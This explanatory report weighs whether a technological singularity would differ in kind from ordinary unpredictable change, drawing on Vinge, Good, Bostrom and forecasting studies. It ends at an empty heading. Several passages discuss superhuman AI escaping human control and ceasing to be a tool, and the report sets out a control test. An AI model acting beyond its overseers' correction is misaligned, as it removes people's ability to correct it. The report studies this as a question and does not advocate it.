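# Whether a Technological Singularity Would Differ in Kind from Ordinary Unpredictable Social Change

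## What is claimed to be different about a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history after which technology would have made it impossible for human life to go on in its present form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops giving a usable value, most often because it goes to infinity. Writers who borrowed the word for history disagree about what would mark the turning point. Some say very fast change, others say the failure of prediction, and others say the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human.

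A common objection to the idea of a singularity is that people never had much foresight or control to lose. Even without superhuman intelligence, people are largely unable to forecast or steer social and technological change, a condition this report calls "ordinary unpredictability". The continuity view is that a singularity would only extend ordinary unpredictability, or that it has already happened, while the break view is that superhuman intelligence would make change different in kind from anything earlier.

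### Von Neumann's singularity and Vinge's

The two views go back to the earliest uses of the word. In *John von Neumann*, a long memoir written after the mathematician's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technical progress and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, without mentioning thinking machines or making clear which of the two men chose the word. Just before it, he described von Neumann's worry that humanity might some day lose its curiosity about science and turn to other things.

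The adjective "essential" may matter, because in the theory of complex functions an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it approaches no value, not even infinity. On the next page Ulam described von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known, and it fails at an essential singularity. If the two men meant the term technically, which nobody can check now, they had in mind a breakdown of extrapolation more than a curve turning vertical.

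Von Neumann's own writing fits the ordinary reading. His 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* describes an "accelerating industrial revolution" that had been under way since the mid-eighteenth century and was now running out of geographical and political room. He expected the trouble to come from familiar kinds of technology on a planet of fixed size.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, read Ulam's sentence the same way. He wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas "for me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhuman minds, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Defenders of the continuity view describe something close to this, a society that produces more technology than it can absorb, but Vinge denied that it was a singularity.

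### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil claim

Vinge took his mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated 1965 by later writers) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". Vinge also quotes Good's proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

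Good's argument depends heavily on his definition. A machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines, so it could readily be expected to design at least one better machine. It does not follow that the series would continue for long or at speed, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Good's point is that people would no longer be needed for invention, and he makes no claim about prediction in this passage.

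Vinge added claims about speed, control and strangeness. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected rapid change afterwards, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, because solutions have to be tried out in the world. Humans can try them out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and that change would run away "beyond any hope of control". He thought that a machine of the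 kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" was his term for a human-equivalent mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. For example, a thousand years of thinking by a dog's mind, however much it was sped up, may still not produce one human insight. The break view depends heavily on the strong kind, because a fast human-type mind would resemble, from outside, a great many able people working for a long time, and we have some historical experience of that.

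Vinge also gave an example of ordinary acceleration in the fuller version of the essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He recalled that when he began writing fiction in the mid-1960s, a new idea could take decades to reach general awareness, and that by the 1990s the delay seemed closer to eighteen months. He acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to criticise the idea. Thirteen did, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Vinge's contributions are collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues' *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). He reduced his position to two points there, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few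 more years of technical progress, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This version omits speed and loss of control. Hanson, who had hoped for a definite thesis to test, was exasperated and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. His complaint is fair but incomplete, because he did not examine the word "qualitatively", and the dispute between the continuity and break views depends largely on what that word means.

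The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a different form of the idea. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he complains that people expect the future to move at the pace they have most recently experienced, when that pace is rising. He calls this trend the law of accelerating returns. According to Sandberg's summary in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better methods for creating the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. Success then attracts more resources, which increases the rate of exponential growth. When one method reaches its limit, as shrinking transistors eventually must, another replaces it and growth continues. Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045, according to a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong. Forecasting a specific year relies on a good deal of predictability,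 at least up to that year. The objection that society is already unpredictable therefore counts, if anything, against his forecast, and does little to show that the event would be nothing new.

### Three schools and three claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had taken part in the 1998 debate, sorted these positions into schools in a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He attributed to each school a modest core claim and a more ambitious one.

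| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Human brains produced all progress so far; improving on them will make the future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
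| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and the process races up to physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might make a forecast for 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing hardware, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person assumes that superhuman minds are predictable after all and that they will not speed up the doubling.

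The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn a similar division in his contribution to Hanson's symposium. He separated Verticality (technical development becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone creates a mind far beyond the best human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks) and Unpredictability. He then asked whether, if the first two claims came true and the third failed, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom called this question purely verbal, but he took seriously the possibility that speed and superintelligence could occur without unpredictability. He understood unpredictability as the very strong claim that knowledge of the world after a singularity is impossible to obtain, not merely scarce. Anyone who believed that would have no reason to try to make a singularity go well, since nothing done beforehand would have foreseeable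 effects. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to include unpredictability in the definition of a singularity.

Sandberg traces the main groupings of the literature to Bostrom and counts nine meanings of "singularity". One is the inflexion point, when progress begins to slow. In another, progress reaches infinity in finite time, which he says few people, if any, find plausible. He adds that the mathematical term has led some critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

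Specialists have since grown wary of the term. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, describes its use as inconsistent and says that people working on AI alignment no longer use it much. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book on superintelligence, Bostrom sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that go by the name. The term "intelligence explosion" has lasted better. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. This claim is about pace, and it is much easier to test than Vinge's claim that the future would be opaque.

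### The two arguments

The continuity view is older than Vinge's 1993 essay. In a post collected by Finney and colleagues, Vinge recalled a 1982 AI conference where an audience member said that the gentlest version of the singularity, in which people and machines merge into a kind of global organism, had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan, another participant, made the same case at length under the heading "been there, done that", using modern firms as his example. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has since also placed the singularity in the past, during the Industrial Revolution.

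1. No individual can predict or control the course of modern society.
2. What marks a singularity is that events exceed human prediction and control.
3. Modern society therefore already bears the mark, and a singularity would bring nothing new in kind.

The case for a break starts from the core claim of the event-horizon school.

1. Human minds produced all earlier social and technological change.
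2. Superhuman minds would produce the change that follows a singularity.
3. Experience of change from one source is no guide to change from a source of a different kind.
4. Earlier experience is therefore no guide to what follows a singularity.

The continuity argument starts from the premise that no individual can predict or steer modern society, but its conclusion follows only if no group or institution can either. That is a much larger claim, and it needs its own evidence. People who divide the work can foresee and control a good deal that none of them could grasp alone. No single engineer could balance a national electricity grid by hand, for example, but grid operators keep it balanced all day with instruments, rules and shifts of staff.

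The phrase "exceeds prediction and control" also combines conditions that often occur separately. A fair roulette wheel is unpredictable, but we understand how it works. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second but cannot control them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades, with predictable results, before anyone could explain how it worked. A driver on a rough road cannot foresee each jolt but can still steer well enough. So even if modern society is unpredictable, its workings may still be explainable, and people may still be able to correct its course. The same caution applies to Vinge, who moves in a few lines from faster progress to the loss of all control, and to anyone who infers from a mind's unpredictability that its reasons would make no sense to us.

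Even if modern society and a world of superhuman minds were equally hard to forecast, they would differ in who was making the inventions, which is the difference that matters to Good and Vinge. The continuity argument is strong against writers who define a singularity by unpredictability alone. To answer the others, its defenders have to show that the new source of change would make no important difference.

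The break argument also depends on a weak premise that its defenders seldom state, which is that past experience would be no guide to what follows. A new source of change makes old experience less reliable, perhaps much less, but not necessarily useless. Superhuman minds would still need energy, and they could not signal faster than light. If there were several of them with competing aims, some of what people know about bargaining might still apply. Vinge himself kept speculating about the world after the singularity, though he said he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that people can expect profound changes from superintelligent beings without being able to say which ideas those beings will have.

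The premise about human minds also needs qualifying, because people have long invented with tools that extend thought. Sullivan pointed out that engineers use one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that anyone could still design a modern chip without its predecessors. On this account, the loop that Yudkowsky expects technology to close is already partly closed, with people inside it. Sullivan saw no reason why the next turn of the loop should be explosive. His example weakens the picture of a sudden shift from unaided brains to machines, but it leaves open what happens when people are no longer part of the loop.

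### What "qualitative" can mean

"Different in kind" and "qualitatively different" can mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence, but writers on both sides use the phrases as though they had one meaning.

A difference in kind can mean a threshold on a scale. Yudkowsky compares the intelligence explosion to a chain of nuclear fissions, and the arithmetic of chain reactions shows how a small difference in degree can have unlimited effects. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements of the same size. Counting the first, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The total is 10 improvements at *k* = 0.9 and 100 at *k* = 0.99, but it has no limit at *k* = 1. The process works the same way at each of these values, but it dies out if *k* is below 1 and otherwise continues until something outside the formula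 stops it.

"Qualitative" can also refer to a new mechanism. One example is the step Vinge describes from natural selection to testing actions in the mind. Adaptation had worked through the death of unfit animals, and it became faster once living animals could imagine the results of an action before trying it.

The phrase can also refer to a new kind of agent, with its own aims and abilities, that people would have to deal with and could no longer simply use. Vinge had this meaning in mind when he replied to another participant, Michael Lorrey, who argued that a singularity is only a horizon that is never reached, because people who become more capable also see further. Vinge conceded that a person who became greater than human would find "horizon" the better word. But he said that the mind's natural flexibility had been enough for past technical horizons, whereas this change would probably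 be as large as the gap between a chimpanzee (or a goldfish) and a human. He compared it to an embryo growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that it seems wrong to speak of the same "us" moving along to better things.

History contains many thresholds and a fair number of new mechanisms, such as writing or the industrial laboratory. If a singularity were only another of these, defenders of the continuity view would have good precedents to cite. New kinds of agent are much rarer. Vinge admitted that he could offer only analogies for what comes after the singularity, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind. A defender of continuity can answer that firms and states are already non-human agents, which raises the question of how closely they resemble the minds Vinge describes.

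### Five tests

The claims differ in many ways, so it helps to ask the same questions about every case either side raises. The five questions below are this report's own way of sorting the claims, and none of the authors above uses them as a set.

1. Pace: does change arrive faster than people and their institutions can respond to it?
2. Foresight: how far ahead can anyone forecast better than an uninformed guess, a distance known as the prediction horizon?
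3. Comprehension: could an informed person follow an explanation of what is happening, even after the fact?
4. Control: can people still correct the course of events when they dislike it?
5. Dependence on people: does the process need human participation in order to continue?

Kurzweil's claims are mostly about the pace of change. Bostrom's Unpredictability is about whether people can foresee what will happen, and Vinge's 1998 restatement is about whether they can understand it. Good's claim about the last invention is that invention would no longer depend on people. His proviso that the machine be docile shows that he treated control as a separate matter, since a machine might take over all inventing and still accept correction.

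The answers can also depend on how superhuman intelligence arrives. In notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge found some appeal in amplifying human intelligence, because it might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. He thought this might not slow the transition at all but could leave room for some thought and control. People who stayed unamplified would be unable to keep pace with such change, though it would still depend on people.

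## How far present-day society can be predicted

The continuity view assumes that nobody can predict or control the course of modern society. Social scientists have spent decades measuring how well people predict it, and their results support a weaker assumption than the continuity view needs.

How far society can be predicted depends largely on what counts as a prediction. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who contributed to Hanson's 1998 symposium, replied to Vinge's remark that the world after a singularity would be unknowable by noting that few predictions are near-certainties like tomorrow's sunrise. When we call an event predictable, we usually mean only that we have reason to give some outcomes a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability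 that he would.

By this standard, a society is unpredictable only if informed people can do no better than give every outcome the same probability. A society can therefore easily count as predictable, but unequal probabilities can also be badly wrong, so someone has to check them against events. A common way to do this is the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, while someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

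### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the matter could be settled without a record of forecasts. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* attacks theories, Marxism among them, that claim to foretell the course of history. In a 1957 preface, he wrote that he could now refute such theories on purely logical grounds. An essay in the online magazine Mises Wire sets out his argument in three steps, roughly as follows.

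1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. No rational method can predict how knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.

A complete prediction of a discovery would already contain the discovery. Anyone who had written down the equations of general relativity in 1900, as a forecast for 1915, would already have had the theory. Popper argued more generally that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

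Popper's conclusion goes further than his premises allow. Births, harvests and geography influence history as well as knowledge, so his premises show only that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on future discoveries. The number of 70-year-olds in a country in 2050 depends mainly on how many people were born there in 1980, and a medical breakthrough would change it only somewhat. People can also foresee that they will learn something without foreseeing what. The astronomers who prepared for the solar eclipse of May 1919 knew roughly when they would find out whether starlight bends as Einstein had calculated, but not what the answer would be. Popper accepted that laws about society could rule some events out, though he denied that they could narrow the possibilities to one.

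Popper's argument gives the continuity view some support. It applied as fully in 1800 as it does now, so if unforeseeable knowledge were enough for a singularity, one would have been under way for as long as science has existed. But the argument doesn't show how far ahead people can predict, which has to be measured by scoring their forecasts. The argument holds equally whether a society makes one important discovery a century or one a week, although people in the slower society could plan decades ahead with some confidence.

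### Songs, families and borders

Predictability is hard to measure partly because history happens only once. If a song becomes a hit, nobody can replay the year to see whether it would become a hit again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this by running the same small history several times. They built a website called the Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and interchangeable audiences, so a lasting difference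 between them had to come from how the downloads built up.

The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The researchers measured this by taking the difference in a song's share of downloads between each pair of worlds, then averaging the differences. The average was larger than the difference between random halves of the group that chose independently, so seeing other people's choices had made success harder to predict. In a second experiment, they listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the download counts harder to ignore. This increased both the differences between worlds and the gap in downloads between popular and unpopular songs.

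Quality still had some effect on a song's success. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured quality by a song's popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A record company with perfect knowledge of the songs and the audience could have avoided the likely failures, but it could not have reliably picked the winner. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and press coverage. But real markets also have established performers, whose past sales help predict how their next record will sell, and the experiment deliberately excluded such performers.

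Fashion may be unusually fickle, and the researchers knew little about each visitor. The Fragile Families Challenge, by contrast, gave forecasters about as much information on people as social science has to offer. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge, which used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The 160 teams of researchers received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: school grades, perseverance, material hardship in the household, eviction, a parent's layoff and a parent's participation in job training. They then had to predict these outcomes for the other families.

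The organisers scored the predictions by

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of guessing the average),

so that 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. In other words, the best methods available removed about a fifth of the squared error in two cases and a twentieth in the rest. A simple model did nearly as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome itself. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin, who interviewed him about the project, that the result had greatly surprised him. He doubted that some 13,001st variable would have made much difference.

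These scores cover six outcomes in one group of families and are easy to misread. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, reports that 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% had experienced a layoff, and warns that *R*² is hard to interpret across outcomes that differ so much in frequency. A forecast that no family would be evicted would be right about 94% of the time, but it would not help a housing charity find the families at risk.

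Forecasts of world politics have a worse reputation than either of these. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and they had trouble beating simple extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators. The Long Now Foundation repeats a popular summary of the book, that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects that reading. The book did not show that the experts were no better than chance. It also had no data beyond three or five years, so it did not show that longer-range forecasting is futile.

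Some of that data became available in 2022, when Tetlock and his colleagues could score all the forecasts from two earlier groups. He had asked 13 people in 1988, and 34 in 1997, how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

| | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
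|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that ended in change within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, non-specialists | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in the score for each extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists did clearly better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons, but no better on borders. Error grew on both subjects the further ahead people forecast, but two and a half times as fast for borders. The fitted trend for non-specialists gives an error score at 25 years of about 0.08 for nuclear weapons and 0.155 for borders. Someone who knew in advance exactly how often change would occur, but nothing about where, and gave every country that same probability would have scored about 0.10 and 0.17. So even 25 years ahead, non-specialists seem to have had some idea of which countries were more likely to change. For these two subjects,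 the prediction horizon lies beyond 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", the groups were small, and the answer scale was so coarse that 65% of all the answers were zero. A single event could also have changed the result. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. On each subject, distance in time and expertise together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in error, and most of the variation came from differences between questions. It therefore makes little sense to speak of a single prediction horizon for society as a whole.

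### Why forecasts fail

Teams in the Fragile Families Challenge used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Sara McLanahan, who had helped lead the Fragile Families study from its beginning, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major part in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables.

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. The most accurate algorithm had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room, where his parents could see him, to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to this. A girl they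 call Bella lost her father, and her schoolwork collapsed. Both events happened after the last round of data that the teams could use, collected when the children were nine, so the data could not have included them.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts. "Irreducible error" is the spread of outcomes among people whose recorded data are identical. "Learning error" is the gap between a model's estimate and the true average for such people. Extra variables reduce irreducible error, because fewer people then look identical, but they can increase learning error. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible profiles, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so a model would have almost nobody with the same profile to learn from. Data on more families would reduce learning error but not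 irreducible error, because it would add no new information about each family.

Charles's bad term made no difference to the average grades of American teenagers. When people act separately, small surprises largely cancel out, so the total stays predictable even though individuals are not. The surprises stop cancelling when people copy one another. In the Music Lab, a few early downloads, partly a matter of luck, attracted later ones, and each song's total became hard to predict. How far small events disturb a whole society therefore depends a good deal on how much its members copy one another.

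Forecasts about society, unlike weather forecasts, can also change the outcome, because people react to them. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure, and a warning can prevent the event it describes. Tetlock's forecasters, on average, overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. They may have misjudged the danger, or governments that shared their worry may have acted on it. The Brier score would be the same in either case, although in the second the forecast failed because people had control over the outcome.

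These studies barely test unpredictability caused by new knowledge, which is the kind Popper had in mind. Tetlock asked about such things as borders and nuclear weapons, and even nuclear weapons were more than forty years old when he asked his first questions. Past forecasts of technology are more relevant, but Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that it is difficult to learn much from them, because forecasters often stated them too vaguely to judge and rarely attached a degree of confidence. The kind of unpredictability most relevant to a singularity has therefore been measured least well.

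### What stays predictable

Open Philanthropy's examples of forecasts precise enough to check include a 1980 projection that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the projection was off by roughly 4%, even though the Soviet Union broke up and the World Wide Web came into use in the meantime. One success is weak evidence about long-range forecasting in general. This projection did well because more than half of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, and the global birth rate seldom changes suddenly.

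Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary greatly. This is how an insurer can stay in business without knowing whose house will burn down. Past frequencies show how quickly confidence in a forecast should fall as the period it covers gets longer. If an event has a chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. At 1% a year, that comes to 63.4% over a century, so a forecast of no change is very likely to be right about the next year but will probably be wrong about the next hundred years.

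Forecasters can also rule some things out. Nielsen drew his examples from physics. A signal faster than light would allow messages into the past, so we have good reason to expect that no future technology will send one. In 1982 researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only physics available since the 1920s. People can therefore learn more about the limits of future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen was much less sure about social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast in present-day society.

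Some people also forecast better than others, partly because of training. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters in that project, a tournament Tetlock helped to run, scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge and were more open-minded. They also benefited from training in probability and from working in teams, and they spent longer revising their forecasts. Some of the world's apparent unpredictability is therefore due to poor forecasting.

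Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's symposium, granted that published predictions of population, weather, sports results or oil prices might be fairly accurate. But he thought these were the wrong things to predict, because they no longer reflected the progress of civilisation. That progress, he argued, depended on how ideas and social and technical structures interacted, and nobody had a relevant model of this. For most people, he wrote, "this Singularity point has already arrived". He expected the future to look about as confusing to them as the present, with only the speed of change being different.

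Chislenko was right that success in predicting easy quantities can be misleading. A demographer in 1980 could have predicted the population of 2000 nearly correctly without knowing how those people would spend their days. But Chislenko was writing about most people, and a few may still understand what most cannot, just as a doctor may find a diagnosis routine when the patient can't follow it. He himself expected that research groups might develop increasingly accurate models of the whole system, and that through them the system would predict its own behaviour better than any of its predecessors had. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. His claim is therefore about who can see ahead, and it doesn't support the premise that nobody can.

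The evidence for his hope about research groups is mixed. The Fragile Families Challenge had a very large research group and excellent data, but its best predictions were only slightly better than those of a model using four variables. Tetlock's specialists had an advantage on one subject but not on the other. Nobody in these studies came close to modeling society as a whole. If the economist Friedrich Hayek was right that the knowledge an economy uses is scattered among its members, no single group could gather enough of it to build such a model.

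### Forecasts by AI and about AI

Language models may be able to predict life outcomes better than the teams of 2020 did. *Large language models predict cognition and education* describes a test in which language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. The models did about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, and in some comparisons better. Essays contain a good deal that questionnaires miss, so some of the error that looks irreducible in survey data may come from the questionnaire format. However, the result comes from a single generation, whose schooling may have differed from that of pupils today, and ability and education are more stable than one term's grades or the loss of a job. Better analysis of essays would still not have predicted the death of Bella's father.

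Forecasts about AI are worse than forecasts about borders. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions, to estimate threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI. Although the two groups had four months to debate and an incentive to share their best arguments, neither persuaded the other to change its views much.

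There is some reason to believe each group, and the earlier results do not settle which deserves more weight. Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and nobody knows which of these AI resembles. Past frequencies do not help either, because no technology has yet wiped out humanity. If the two groups' probabilities are far apart, at least one group must be badly wrong. But agreement would have been weak evidence that they were right, since the 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge made similar predictions that were mostly wrong.

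The premise of the continuity argument is partly right. Nobody can predict which song, idea or accident will matter, and forecasts of new knowledge are poor in the cases where they can be scored. But people can foresee some things several decades ahead and others hardly at all, so they do have foresight to lose. If they could forecast borders only two years ahead instead of more than 25, or if population forecasts became as unreliable as forecasts of hit songs, the world would be much less predictable than it is now. The unpredictability of modern life does not show that such a change has already happened, and it is no reason to think that the change would make little difference.

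## Whether the Industrial Revolution was already a singularity

Present-day forecasts cannot show whether people could once predict further ahead than they can now. If a single upheaval reduced that ability, industrialisation is the obvious candidate. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argues that the singularity happened during the "long nineteenth century", usually dated from the French Revolution to the First World War, and was over by the end of 1918.

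He made his argument in a short blog post, introducing it as a "semi-crank pet notion". Most of the post is a list of six changes that people expect from a singularity, each followed by "Check". He left out the evidence, but it is easy to find for most of the items.

### Shalizi's checklist

Shalizi begins with exponential but unpredictable growth of technology. The growth was exponential by at least one measure: the power supplied by British steam engines rose from about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 9.7 million in 1907, an average of a little over 5% a year (Crafts 2003, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*). Whether the growth was also unpredictable depends on how well people at the time forecast it.

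There is good evidence that the change was disorienting. Agriculture employed 37% of the British labour force in 1759, 24% in 1841 and 12% in 1911 (Broadberry 2022, *British Economic Growth and Development*). By the 1851 census, more people in England and Wales lived in towns than in the countryside. Shalizi also claims that industry annihilated the old limits of space and time, which is an understandable exaggeration. News of Abraham Lincoln's assassination in April 1865 took about twelve days to reach London by ship. After a lasting transatlantic telegraph cable opened in 1866, such news took minutes or hours.

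The claim that people embraced a fusion with machines is weaker. Factory workers had to keep pace with their machines, and the Italian Futurists published a manifesto in 1909 praising the beauty of racing cars. But Vinge expected closer links with computers to make people more intelligent, and tending a loom did not do that for weavers.

The last two items are what Shalizi calls vast, inhuman systems of calculation and control, meaning markets and bureaucracies, and the drive of these systems to expand. The Railway Clearing House in London, founded in 1842, is a small example of such a system. Its clerks divided the fare for each long journey among the companies whose lines the passenger had used. By 1914, European states had expanded to rule all of Africa except Ethiopia and Liberia. Shalizi apologises for the word "drive" and avoids "purpose" because he thinks these systems are not intelligent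 in the way people are. This seems right for markets, but governments chose to conquer much of Africa, and calling the conquest a system's drive leaves out the people who ordered it.

The list leaves out superhuman intelligence, and the systems Shalizi describes calculate without being minds. His argument therefore works best against writers who don't define a singularity by superhuman intelligence.

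If industrialisation was a singularity, then at least one past change differed in kind from what came before. Anyone who accepts this can no longer defend the continuity view by arguing that social change is always more of the same, and has to explain why a second break could not happen.

### DeLong's longer revolution

In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), the economic historian Brad DeLong gives a reason for treating industrialisation as a change in kind. Before about 1800, he argues, an economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as background and had to look across some 500 years to see it change. From about 1750, economic change became fast enough to drive the rest of history. In the richest societies, most people no longer grow food or make things by hand, as nearly everyone once did.

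DeLong divides this history into two stages. The British Industrial Revolution, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the years from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow.

In DeLong's *Slouching Tweetstorm*, the turning point comes around 1870, with the arrival of globalisation, the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation.

In *Slouching Towards Utopia*, DeLong (2022) measures the change with an index of technology, *H* = *y*√*P*, where *y* is average income and *P* is population. The index includes population because supporting more people at the same income on the same land takes better technology. The growth rate of *H* is the growth rate of average income plus half that of population. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress*, he put this rate at about 1.7% a year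 for the world between 1870 and 1913, four times the average of the preceding century. The square root is a judgement, and a different weight for population would give a different number. Estimates of world income before 1870 are also partly guesswork, so the figure is only a rough guide to the size of the change.

DeLong endorses Shalizi's claim, but his own timeline doesn't fit it well. Shalizi dates the end of the singularity to 1918, while DeLong thought in 2013 that most of humanity was still on the way to an industrial standard of living and that getting there would take much of the next two centuries. The economist J. W. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, sides with Shalizi and adds that innovation had been slower over the past half-century than over any other since the late 1700s. If he is right, the change is over, and people have since been living with its results.

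### What able people expected

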